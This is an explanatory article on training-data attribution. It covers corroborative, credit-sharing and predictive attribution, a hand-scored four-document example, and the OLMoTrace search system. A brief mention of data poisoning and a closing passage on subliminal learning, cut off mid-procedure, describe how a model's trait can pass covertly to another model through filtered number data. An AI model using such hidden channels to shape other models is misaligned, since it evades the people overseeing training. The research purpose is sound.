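# Three questions in training-data attribution: which examples resemble an output, how credit should be divided, and what retraining would change

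## What training-data attribution is and how its three questions were separated

Training-data attribution studies how a machine-learning model's behaviour relates to the examples it learned from. An attribution method starts from something the model did, such as answering a question or labelling a photograph, and gives each training example a score for its connection to that behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main applications: choosing training data, tracing where a model got a fact, attacking or defending a model through its data, and supporting the emerging trade in data.

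A high score means different things in different attribution methods. In one method, it means that a training document contains the claim the model made. In another, it means that the document receives a large share of the credit for the model's performance. In a third, it means that the model would have behaved differently if the document had been left out of training. A document can easily fit one of these descriptions and not the others, but for some years researchers used the same word for all three.

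### From training set to score

A training set, D, is a list of n examples, z₁ to zₙ. An example is a picture with its label for an image classifier, or a stretch of text for a language model. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. A loss measures how badly the model does on an example. The usual loss for a language model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. A text with probability 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one with probability 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3.

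Training lowers the average loss over D in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which gives the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest and the rate of that increase. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The result of all these steps is the trained model.

To attribute a behaviour, someone then picks a query, which is an input, alone or with the model's output, whose connection to the training data they want to understand. They also pick a quantity to measure, f(θ), such as the loss on that one output or the model's accuracy over a whole test set. An attribution method then assigns each training example a number for that query or quantity, called its attribution score.

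The oldest way to get such a score comes from statisticians who worried about outliers, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, recount. They give the case of a set of points that follow the line y = 2x, plus one stray point at x = 5 and y = 1.2, where the line would have given 10. Least-squares regression, the standard way of fitting a line, tilts so far towards the stray point that it predicts all the points poorly. Delete that point, fit again, and the line returns to where it should be. The difference between the two fits is the stray point's leave-one-out effect. For any model and any example zᵢ,

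Δᵢ = f(θ₋ᵢ) − f(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters after training on all of D, and θ₋ᵢ for the parameters after training on D without zᵢ, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. If f is the loss on a query, a positive Δᵢ means that the loss rose once the example was gone, so the example had been helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd call helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents.

Computing Δᵢ exactly for every example takes n extra training runs, which is infeasible for a large model, so much of the field's work goes into estimating it. An influence function, for example, is a formula that estimates the effect of giving one example slightly more or less weight, without retraining.

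The leave-one-out effect is too narrow to define what a training example did. Suppose two documents in the training set state the same fact, and either one alone would have taught it to the model. If one is removed, the model still answers correctly, so each document has a leave-one-out effect of about zero. If both are removed, the model can no longer answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Zero correctly predicts the effect of removing a single document, but it is a poor basis for paying the two authors, who together supplied the fact. A reader who only wants to check the answer can use either document, whatever the effect of removing it.

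### Three questions and what would count as a wrong answer

The reader who wants to check the answer is asking the corroborative question: which sources match, resemble or support the output? A set of sources answers this question. A person can show that a source does not belong in the set by reading it and finding that the claim neither appears in it nor follows from it. This does not require retraining the model or knowing how it was trained.

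Paying the two authors raises the game-theoretic question of how to divide credit for a model's performance among its training examples. The answer gives each example a share of a total, according to fairness rules fixed in advance. Cherian's reading-group slides, *Data Attribution*, give three such rules. An example that never changes performance, whatever other examples it joins, receives nothing. Two examples that always make the same difference receive the same amount. If the performance measure is the sum of two measures, each example's share is the sum of its shares under the two. The best-known scheme, Data Shapley, averages the difference an example makes over all the orders in which the examples could be added. A proposed division is wrong if it breaks its own rules or poorly estimates the shares they imply. Whether those are the right rules for paying people is a separate dispute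 that retraining cannot settle.

The predictive question is what the model would do if its developers had trained it on a different set of examples. The answer is a function that takes a list of training examples and forecasts the model's behaviour. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, define predictive attribution as an explicit function that is fast to compute and approximates the true relation between datasets and model outputs. Finding the true output for any one dataset normally requires a full training run. In practice the forecast is often linear, as *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) sets out, with each example given a coefficient that serves as its attribution score and the forecast depending on the sum of the coefficients for the chosen dataset.

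Such a forecast can be tested directly by training the model on the altered dataset and comparing the result with the prediction. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* measures the gap by mean squared error, while Ilyas and Engstrom use the correlation between the ranking of predicted losses and the ranking of actual ones. However, two training runs on identical data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random. A standard predictive method can therefore only forecast how a newly trained model would behave on average, and even the best such method would have some error on any single run. Missing the forecast on one retrained model is only weak evidence against it, but becomes strong evidence if the miss is consistent across many models.

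### One word in two fields

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) made the first careful separation of these questions, distinguishing two of them in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They noticed that two research communities with little contact were using "attribution" to mean different things. In natural language processing, attributing an output meant finding a source that supports it, as a citation does. In the core machine-learning community, it meant finding the training examples that had influenced the model. They called these corroborative and contributive attribution.

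Worledge and colleagues thought that many applications need both sources that support an output and information about the training data behind it. A law firm that drafts documents with a language model needs sources showing that a draft complies with local law, and those sources may have nothing to do with the model's training. The firm may also want to know which training documents the draft borrows from. A citation does little to explain why the model made a claim, so it gives developers little to correct if the claim is false. Worledge and colleagues also complained that influence methods sometimes flag training documents whose content has no bearing on the output. This is a drawback for someone looking for the source of misinformation, but not for someone predicting the effect of retraining, provided the flagged documents really do change the model.

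Their framework defines both kinds in the same way. It uses a claim c from the model's output, a collection of possible sources, and an evaluator v that scores how well a source s qualifies as an attribution for c. The attribution set contains every pair of claim and source for which v(c, s) reaches a chosen cutoff, so it depends on the evaluator and on where the sources come from.

Worledge and colleagues describe three common corroborative evaluators, each of which gives a yes or a no:

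- Exact match: the words of the claim appear verbatim in the source.
- Valid paraphrase: the claim, written out as a full sentence, rewords something in the source and is true under the same conditions.
- Textual entailment: the claim follows logically from the source.

Entailment is the most permissive of these, and most citation systems are designed to establish it. In ordinary language it is also approximate. Human judges and automated systems may disagree about whether one sentence follows from another because they rely on different background knowledge.

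A contributive evaluator instead compares the model with a counterfactual one trained without s. Worledge and colleagues propose two versions. The counterfactual contribution to loss is how much the loss on the original output would differ, which is close to the leave-one-out effect above. Under the counterfactual contribution to the output, s is contributive if the text that the counterfactual model produces no longer corroborates the original claim.

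Their running example is a model that is asked "What is the diameter of the moon?" and outputs "3,475 kilometers". Suppose that without a certain document the model would have output "At least 3,000 kilometers". The original claim does not follow from this vaguer answer, so under the entailment version the document was contributive. If the model would instead have output "3,475,000 meters", the document was not contributive, because the claim is the same in different units. Under an exact-match version, the document would be contributive in this second case too, because the string has changed. The same might be true under the loss version, because a model that has switched to metres may give the original string a much lower probability, and the loss does not measure whether the two answers mean the same thing.

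That is a good argument for looking at outputs, but it makes attribution much harder to estimate. Gradient-based estimates work on quantities that vary smoothly, as the loss does, and a yes-or-no verdict on a sentence does not. Worledge and colleagues presented the output version as a new idea for others to pursue, and noted that existing methods all used the loss.

The definitions also imply that a contributive source must come from the training data, whereas a corroborating source can be any document, including one published after training ended, and that a corroborative attribution set does not depend on the model. If a different model had given the same diameter, the same astronomy page would support it just as well. Researchers had accordingly tested corroborative attributions by asking people whether the source supports the claim, and contributive ones by methods that include leave-one-out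 retraining.

Other researchers soon applied the two terms beyond training data. *ContextCite* (2024) applies them to the documents in a user's prompt and describes a case where the two kinds of attribution give different results. If a model misreads a passage and makes a false statement, a corroborative search may find nothing, because no passage supports the statement, while a contributive method would still find the misread passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still makes the same distinction as Worledge and colleagues.

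### Splitting the contributive side

Someone who asks "How important was this example to the model?" may want a forecast of what retraining would change or a fair share of credit, as the case of the two identical documents showed. Ilyas, Georgiev, Engstrom and Park separated these two purposes in *Data Attribution at Scale*, a tutorial at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that sorted the field into corroborative, game-theoretic and predictive attribution. Cherian's slides give citation generation as the example of corroborative attribution, Data Shapley as the example of game-theoretic attribution, and influence functions and datamodels (simple functions that predict a model's output from its list of training examples) as examples of predictive attribution.

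The fourth chapter of the tutorial's notes, *IV: Data attribution in the wild*, explains what an example's "importance" could mean in each category. For a linear predictive method, it is the effect that including the example in training has on the prediction. Under Data Shapley, it is the example's "fair payoff" from the model's performance. In the corroborative case, it could be the distance between the training example and the query, which does not involve the model.

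Distance is a narrower idea than the one Worledge and colleagues had. Two sentences that give different diameters for the moon are nearly identical by most measures of distance but contradict each other. A long encyclopedia article that mentions the correct diameter once may be far from the query and still entail the answer. The choice of distance makes more sense in context, because the definition comes from the chapter's opening part, on debugging, where the worked example is an image classifier. Photographs contain no statements that could entail one another, so resemblance is about the only way one can corroborate another.

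The debugging case also shows roughly how much an attribution can establish. A classifier mislabels a photograph of a plane against a sunset. A predictive method identifies the training images that mattered most, and these suggest that the model associates sunsets with boats. The chapter presents this as a hypothesis, which one could test by removing the sunset from the photograph and seeing whether the label changes.

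The tutorial concentrates on prediction because a good forecast has many uses, including three tasks that a list of supporting documents would not help with. The first is choosing training data, which becomes a search for the subset with the lowest forecast loss. The second is machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of certain examples from a finished model. This can be done by forecasting what a model trained without those examples would output, then adjusting the existing model to match. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) takes this approach using datamodels, and Park (2024), in *Machine Learning through the Lens of Data*, reports unlearning with much less computation than earlier methods. The third is data poisoning, in which an attacker uses the forecast to choose training examples that will corrupt a model.

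### Sorting by purpose and sorting by technique

Most surveys of the field group methods by how they work. Hammoudeh and Lowd divide seven prominent methods into those that retrain the model on different subsets of the data and those that compare gradients. This grouping is useful to an engineer with limited resources, but it puts leave-one-out and the Shapley value in the same class because both involve retraining, even though leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one example and the Shapley value divides a total among examples. It also puts influence functions in a different class from leave-one-out, although researchers derived them as a fast approximation to it, as Deng and colleagues explain.

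Deng and colleagues use finer groups: influence functions, weighted marginal contributions, methods that track training, and simulators that learn to imitate retraining. Data Shapley and related methods have their own group, which happens to bring this scheme closer to one that sorts methods by purpose. Similarity-based methods go under "others". They are hard to place in any scheme that sorts methods by how they measure influence, because similarity alone does not measure influence.

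Attribution scores depend on the method used. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, sorted 12 methods by the information they use: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), or overlapping words. They ran the methods on five tasks with seven fine-tuned language models and compared how each pair of methods scored the training documents for each query. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well. Agreement between methods that used different kinds was low and varied with the task, though it was stable from one model to another.

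Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the different kinds of method capture distinct notions of influence that only partly overlap. Their experiment measured agreement between methods but did not include retraining, which they considered intractable at this scale, so it does not show which method came closest to the real effect of the data. It does undermine the practice of using word overlap or embedding similarity as a substitute for gradient methods because they take less compute. Earlier studies had found that these simpler methods did about as well on certain practical tasks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest this may be because two methods can agree often enough for the task on which of two documents matters more, even when their rankings of the whole training set differ.

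Researchers who agree that they want a prediction can still be predicting different things. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) examines systems whose later training data depends on what they have already learned, and finds that disputes about attribution in these systems usually concern which counterfactual is under study, and seldom the quality of the estimates. A researcher who removes an early experience from such a system's history has to choose whether to keep the later data as recorded or let the altered system collect its own. They also have to specify what they are removing (an item in a dataset, or one occasion on which the system encountered it) and what they will measure at the end. Researchers who make different choices can correctly report different scores for the same example.

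## Four training documents, scored by hand

An invented example with four training documents is small enough to answer all three questions exactly. Someone asks a language model "Where was Ida Brandt born?" and it answers "Lund". Its whole training set is:

- A: "Ida Brandt was born in Lund."
- B: "Lund is the birthplace of Ida Brandt."
- C: "Where was Ida Holm born?"
- D: "Q: What is the capital of Peru? A: Lima."

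Suppose the model answers correctly only after training on D and at least one of A and B. D has nothing to do with Ida Brandt, but the model needs it to learn the format because no other document shows a question followed by an answer. A and B state the same fact, so the model needs only one of them. C makes no difference. The value of a training set S, written v(S), is 1 if a model trained on S answers correctly and 0 otherwise.

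Real models rarely learn a fact from a single sentence, and their answers can vary from one training run to the next. An invented rule is useful because it gives the result of every possible retraining. Four documents can form 16 training sets, counting the empty one, and six of these have a value of 1: {A, D}, {B, D} and {A, B, D}, each with or without C.

### Resemblance and support

A simple measure of resemblance is the number of distinct words the query and a document share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

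| Document | Shared words | Distinct words | Similarity | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | No |
| A | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | Yes |
| B | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 14 | 0 | No |

C comes first, although it is a question about someone else and doesn't give anyone's birthplace. B comes third, although any reader could answer the query from it, because it has "birthplace" where the query has "born". The ranking also depends on what counts as the query. If the query includes the model's answer, "Lund", A rises to 5/7, or 0.71, and moves ahead of C, which falls to 4/7, or 0.57. B is still behind C, at 0.30.

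The entailment test that Worledge and colleagues describe gives a cleaner result. The model's full claim is that Ida Brandt was born in Lund, which follows from A and from B but not from C or D. Exact match is more sensitive to wording. Only A contains the full sentence, but both A and B contain the word "Lund".

D fails all of these tests and would not help a reader check the answer. But without D, the model would not have answered correctly.

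### Dividing the credit

The full training set has a value of 1, and the game-theoretic question is how to divide that 1 among the four documents. A document's marginal contribution to a set of other documents is the rise in value when it joins them. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions over every order in which the documents could be added. C never changes the value, so it gets 0, and the count can leave it out. That leaves six orders:

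| Order | Value after each addition | Document that brings the value to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 0, 0, 1 | D |
| A, D, B | 0, 1, 1 | D |
| B, A, D | 0, 0, 1 | D |
| B, D, A | 0, 1, 1 | D |
| D, A, B | 0, 1, 1 | A |
| D, B, A | 0, 1, 1 | B |

D brings the value to 1 in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B each do so in one order, so each gets 1/6. The shares add up to 1, as they must. Yu (2025) works through the same game in *Model Interpretability*, with numbered players instead of documents, and gets the same shares.

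A's share is small because B states the same fact. Without B, the model would need both A and D, and each would get 1/2. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) describes the general pattern, in which a data point becomes less valuable when similar points join the training set. Together, A and B get 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 A would get if B were absent. The difference goes to D, which has no substitute.

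This makes the shares sensitive to how people package their data. If A's author submits a second copy under another name, the training set has three interchangeable statements of the fact. Each gets 1/12, and D gets 3/4. A's author still has 1/6 in total and so gains nothing, but B's author drops from 1/6 to 1/12. D's author could gain by splitting D into "Q: What is the capital of Peru?" and "A: Lima." If the model needs both halves to learn the format, each gets 5/12, which raises the total for the same text from 2/3 to 5/6.

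In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove that no scheme can both pay every submitted identity its exact Shapley value and rule out gains of this kind. In their tests on synthetic classification tasks, contributors who submitted duplicates and near-duplicates under false names received 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley values. Their remedy is to group apparent copies and variants and compute shares for the groups, which reduced the figure to 0.96.

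In the Ida Brandt example, grouping A with B leaves two players, the fact and the format, and each gets 1/2. If A and B split their half equally, they get 1/4 each. The grouping therefore moves 1/6 of the total credit from D to A and B, although the model and its data are unchanged.

Grouping also depends on a good measure of resemblance. By word overlap, A is closer to C (3/8) than to B (3/10), so a scheme based on word overlap would group A with the useless document C before grouping it with its paraphrase B. Burnat and Davidson add that resemblance does not help detect a clean split like that of D, whose halves have little in common. That would take other evidence, such as records linking the two accounts.

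### Removing documents

A document's leave-one-out effect is its marginal contribution to the set of all the others. Because v measures success rather than loss, the effect is how much v drops when the document is removed. Removing D lowers v from 1 to 0, so D has an effect of 1. Removing A, B or C leaves v at 1, so each has an effect of 0.

A and C have the same score for different reasons: B can substitute for A, whereas C is useless. The difference appears only when more than one document is removed. Removing A and C together has no effect, but removing A and B together causes a drop of 1.

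*Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) makes this point about exact duplicates and, like Burnat and Davidson, responds by scoring groups of examples. *Integrated Influence* (2025) distinguishes information unique to an example from information it shares with others. Leave-one-out removes only the unique part, because the other examples still contain the shared part. *Integrated Influence* treats this as a bias in the measurement and proposes altering the training data instead of deleting examples. But 0 is the correct effect of removing A alone. The error comes from adding A's 0 to B's 0 and concluding that both documents can be removed without effect.

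Adding A and B separately to a set containing only D produces the opposite error. Each raises the value by 1, but adding both also raises it by only 1. Single additions therefore overstate the joint effect of redundant documents, whereas single removals understate it.

The gap can be much larger when many examples can substitute for one another. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) considers a model that classifies a test example correctly only if it has trained on more than half of a group of related examples. Suppose the group has ten members, so the model needs at least six, and each member has a 90% chance of being in the training set. One member makes a difference only when exactly five of the other nine are present, which happens about 0.7% of the time. Removing any five members guarantees failure, so the average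 success rate falls from 99.8% to zero, a drop about 27 times the sum of their separate effects. The paper shows that this ratio can grow exponentially with the number of examples removed.

As a partial remedy, they also suggest forecasting the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of being right and the probability of being wrong). A probability levels off as it nears 1, so removing one example barely changes it, but the log-odds keep rising. In a smoother version of their model, separate effects on the log-odds add up exactly. This would not help with Ida Brandt, because probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds.

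### Forecasting every retraining

A linear forecast adds the coefficients of the documents present to a fixed number, the intercept. No such forecast can be right for all 16 training sets. The value is 1 for the full set and stays at 1 when only A or only B is removed, so a forecast that is right in all three cases must give A and B coefficients of 0. It would then also forecast 1 when both are removed, but the true value is 0.

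The best that one can do is to make the errors small. If all 16 training sets count equally, the linear forecast with the lowest mean squared error is

forecast = −1/4 + (1/4)A + (1/4)B + 0·C + (3/4)D

where each letter stands for 1 if the document is present and 0 if it is absent.

These coefficients are the documents' Banzhaf values. A document's Banzhaf value is the average of its marginal contributions to all subsets of the other documents, with each subset weighted equally. If we leave out C again, D contributes 0 to the empty subset and 1 to each of the other three (A alone, B alone, and A with B), so its average is 3/4. A contributes 1 when D is present without B and 0 in its other three cases, so its average is 1/4. B's average is also 1/4, because A and B have interchangeable roles.

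*Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (Hammer and Holzman, 1992) explains why the two sets of numbers match. It proves that the best linear fit, weighting all subsets equally, is the only linear function with the same average value as the true function and the same average effect for each variable. Adding a document always changes a linear forecast by that document's coefficient, so the coefficient must equal the document's average marginal contribution.

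The intercept must then make the average forecast equal the average value. Each document is present in half of the training sets, so the intercept is the average value minus half the sum of the coefficients, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows in its proof of the result. Six of the 16 sets have a value of 1, so the average is 3/8. The coefficients sum to 5/4, so the intercept is 3/8 − 5/8 = −1/4.

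Hammer and Holzman also give a formula that provides an independent check. The rule for Ida Brandt can be written as v = AD + BD − ABD, where the last term corrects for counting the full case twice. Their formula replaces each product with its own best linear fit:

- AD becomes −1/4 + (A + D)/2.
- BD becomes −1/4 + (B + D)/2.
- ABD becomes −1/4 + (A + B + D)/4.

Adding the fits for AD and BD and subtracting the fit for ABD gives the same forecast as before.

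The table compares this forecast with two others, which both start from the full value of 1. One subtracts the missing documents' Shapley values, and the other subtracts their leave-one-out effects.

| Training set | True value | Best linear fit | Using Shapley values | Using leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four documents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without A | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Without A and B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
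| Without D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Mean squared error, all 16 sets | | 0.063 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

All three are badly wrong about losing A and B together. The model would have no chance of answering correctly, but subtracting the Shapley values of A and B gives 1 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. The best linear fit does a little better at 0.50. Losing both A and B lowers the chance of a correct answer by 1 if D is present and by 0 if D is absent. A linear forecast has to use one figure for both cases, and the fit uses the average, 1/2.

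The forecast from leave-one-out effects has the highest mean squared error, even though it is exactly right for 14 of the 16 training sets. It is off by 1 for the other two, D alone and C with D, and squaring gives large errors more weight. This forecast is the best choice for someone who plans to remove only one document.

The error of 0.063, or exactly 1/16, is the lowest that any choice of coefficients can achieve. Raw error can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the quality of the scores, so *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* judges a set of scores by how far its error exceeds that of the best linear forecast. The Shapley forecast's excess error is 1/12 − 1/16, or 1/48.

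The best fit also depends on how the training sets are weighted. Weighting all 16 equally amounts to including each document with probability 1/2. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) extends Hammer and Holzman's approach to unequal weights, and Saunshi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for datamodels with any inclusion probability p. Each coefficient is still a document's average marginal contribution, now over training sets that include each document with probability p. D's coefficient is 1 − (1 − p)², the chance that at least one of A and B is present. A's coefficient is p(1 − p), the chance that D is present and B is not.

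If p is 0.9, D's coefficient is 0.99, those of A and B are 0.09 each, and the intercept is about −0.16. The forecast without A improves from 0.75 to 0.92, and the forecast without D improves from 0.25 to 0.02. But the forecast with neither A nor B worsens from 0.50 to 0.83. Fewer than 1% of the training sets now contain D and neither A nor B, so errors on them add little to the fit's total error.

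With 16 training sets, one can check every case. Methods used in practice have to estimate their coefficients from a sample of retrained models, and the results depend on how they do it. *Datamodels* (2022) reports that linear functions fitted to predict model outputs did so significantly better than estimates of average influence, although the two are closely related mathematically.

### The same contributions under different tests

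D's Shapley value, Banzhaf value and leave-one-out effect all come from the same four marginal contributions. They differ only in how much weight each contribution gets:

| D joins | Marginal contribution | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight | Leave-one-out weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
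| Weighted total | | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |

Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the Shapley value as a generalisation of leave-one-out that averages over all possible subsets. But we judge a share of credit by whether it follows fairness rules, and a forecast by its error. Retraining without A and B would show that the forecast of 0.50 was wrong, but it would not show that 1/6 was an unfair share for either document.

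The Shapley value also solves a fitting problem. Hammer and Holzman cite a theorem that, among all divisions that add up to the full value, the Shapley values have the smallest squared error under a particular set of weights, which depend on the number of documents in each training set. With equal weights, requiring the shares to add up to 1 lowers every Banzhaf value in the example by 1/16. D then gets 11/16, A and B get 3/16 each, and C gets −1/16, so C's author would owe money for a document that had no effect. Hammer and Holzman regard this as a serious drawback in a scheme for dividing a total, and it breaks the rule that an example that never changes performance receives nothing. The negative share would not matter to someone who only wanted a forecast that was exact for the full and empty training sets.

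The Banzhaf values give C nothing, but they add up to 5/4, so using them as payments would mean paying out 1.25 for a model worth 1. Wang and Jia point out that the total does not matter for tasks such as finding bad data, which need only a ranking. For payments, one could divide each value by 5/4, which gives D 0.6 and A and B 0.2 each. The payments then add up to 1, but as a forecast with no intercept they have a mean squared error of 0.085, slightly higher than that of the Shapley values.

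## OLMoTrace: matching a model's words to its training text

Anyone can read four documents about Ida Brandt and see which ones support the model's answer, but the training text of a large language model runs to billions of documents, and few developers publish it. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) points out that even when a dataset of a dozen terabytes is published, it is hard to know what it contains if nobody can search it.

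OLMoTrace is a search system for this purpose from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute that publishes the full training data of its language models. It takes a model's response, finds passages that appear word for word in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe it as the first system to do this in real time across a full training set of trillions of tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes.)

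### From a response to a list of documents

For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the largest model it covered at launch, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. About 99% of the tokens are from pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The rest are from later stages, including 1.7 million documents used to turn the model into an assistant.

Ai2 indexes this text in advance with infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections. Infini-gram takes the text from each position in the training text onwards and sorts these strings in dictionary order. Strings that begin with the same phrase are then next to each other, so a search can find the phrase by halving the list about 40 times.

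OLMoTrace first finds every span of the response that appears word for word in the training data. A span must begin and end with whole words, cannot continue past a full stop or a line break, and cannot lie inside a longer span that also qualifies. Checking every possible span against the whole text would take far too long, so OLMoTrace does one lookup per starting position in a sorted list of passages from the training data. Suppose that a response ends with "born in Lund and raised in Malmö". OLMoTrace looks up everything from "born" onwards. The list may not contain that text, but the search still finds where it would belong, perhaps between "born in Lund and raised by her aunt" and "born in Lund in 1931". Because the list is sorted, one of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with the response. Here, the longest match that starts at "born" is "born in Lund and raised".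 OLMoTrace runs the lookups for all starting positions in parallel and discards any span that lies inside another.

Many of these spans are stock phrases. To pick out the distinctive ones, OLMoTrace multiplies the training-data frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products. This favours long spans and rare words. For example, three tokens that each make up 1% of the training data have a product of one in a million, while two tokens that each make up 0.001% have a product of one in ten billion, so the shorter span counts as more distinctive. OLMoTrace keeps one span for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 spans for a response of 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but these led to less relevant documents.

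For each remaining span, OLMoTrace retrieves up to ten passages that contain it, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight, so the full highlighted text may not appear in any single document. Finally, it ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt together with the response.

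Liu and colleagues timed the search and retrieval on 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use, in which the responses averaged 458 tokens. The average time was 4.46 seconds.

At its launch in April 2025, OLMoTrace covered the 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2 Instruct and a smaller model, OLMoE (Ai2, *Going beyond open data*). Ai2 added the Olmo 3 family that November (*Olmo 3*, 2025). The core code is open source, but other developers need access to a model's full training data to use it.

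### How relevant the documents are

Liu and colleagues asked a human expert to rate the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match in topic and scope). They then had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rate documents on the same scale. Its ratings mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73), so they used its ratings to guide changes to the system. A document counts as relevant if it scores 2 or 3.

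| Version and judge | Mean score, first document | Mean score, top five | Relevant, first document | Relevant, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 | 63.0% | 46.2% |
| Early version, GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| Final version, GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 | 63.3% | 55.1% |

No human rated the final version. GPT-4o both guided the changes and scored the result, so some of the improvement may reflect biases in its ratings. Even by those ratings, more than a third of the documents at the top of the list were not relevant.

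The ratings also measure only whether a document is on the right topic. In the rubric's example, a user asks about breast cancer symptoms, and a passage about a side effect of treatment scores 2, which counts as relevant. That passage could not confirm anything the model wrote about symptoms.

### Matching words and supporting a claim

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the response, or as evidence or citations for it. Some descriptions of OLMoTrace are less cautious. Ai2 promised in its announcement of Olmo 3 that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why". HKUST Library told readers of its guide, *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, that they could verify the origins of a model's outputs.

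An exact match does not show whether a document is evidence for a claim, because that depends on what the document says. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021) proposed a test for this called "attributable to identified sources". A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to P, s".

Document B in the Ida Brandt example passes this test, although it words the claim differently. A document that reads "Few historians still believe that Ida Brandt was born in Lund" would fail, because readers would not agree that, according to this document, she was born in Lund. OLMoTrace could still highlight the claim in that document, because the claim appears there word for word and a span may start in the middle of a sentence.

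If a model writes "She was born there", a judge has to work out who "she" is and where "there" is before applying the test. Rashkin and colleagues therefore have human judges decide first whether they can understand the statement in its context, and then whether the source supports all of it. Their definition assumes a generic speaker of the language, but real judges differ, so researchers usually collect several judgements. An automatic judge is typically a language model that estimates the probability that the claim follows from the source. The researcher sets the minimum probability that counts as support. A source can be wrong, so neither kind of judge determines whether the claim is true.

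Two measures summarise how well a system answers the corroborative question. Precision is the share of returned sources that support a claim in the response. Coverage is the share of claims in the response that have at least one supporting source. Suppose a model writes that Ida Brandt was born in Lund and died in Oslo, and a system returns documents A and C. A supports the claim about Lund and C supports neither claim, so precision is 1/2. Neither document supports the claim about Oslo, so coverage is also 1/2. A judge can calculate both measures by comparing texts, without retraining the model or having access to it.

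OLMoTrace can highlight many phrases in a response even when none of the matched documents are about the response's subject. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself, and the output wrongly described him as a co-founder of the company co:here and an employee of Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a document about another man. None of the documents he saw were about him. The search had worked correctly, since the phrases were in the training data, but the documents didn't help in checking the biography. This was one trial, on a person about whom the model seems to have had little information.

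### Why a match may not be a cause

Ai2's example of a successful match is the sentence "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair," which it reports appears in ten training documents. OLMoTrace displays at most ten documents for any one span, so the true number could be much higher. Like documents A and B in the Ida Brandt example, these documents can substitute for one another. Even removing every copy might not change the answer, because other pages probably give the same fact in different words, which an exact-match search does not find.

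The model may also be able to produce the matching text without having memorised it. OLMo 2 solved a mathematics competition problem, and its post-training data contains one line of its working, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. Ai2 comments that the model could easily have learned the line through memorisation. But a model that had learned the general formula from other examples could have written the same line, and the match does not show which happened.

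Liu and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic. It assumes that training examples sharing wording with an output are likely to have influenced it. This assumption is more plausible for a group of documents than for one. If a model repeats a long, unusual sentence that appears hundreds of times in its training data, the copies together are very likely the reason. Schoenegger and Roth found that word-overlap and gradient methods often score the same documents differently, which is another reason for caution. Retraining without the matching documents would test their influence directly, but it is rarely affordable at this scale.

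### Causes that leave no match

The inference also fails in the other direction, because training data can change a model's behaviour without sharing any words with the result. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a striking case in July 2025, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended their experiments on models that anyone can download. The procedure has four steps:

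1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
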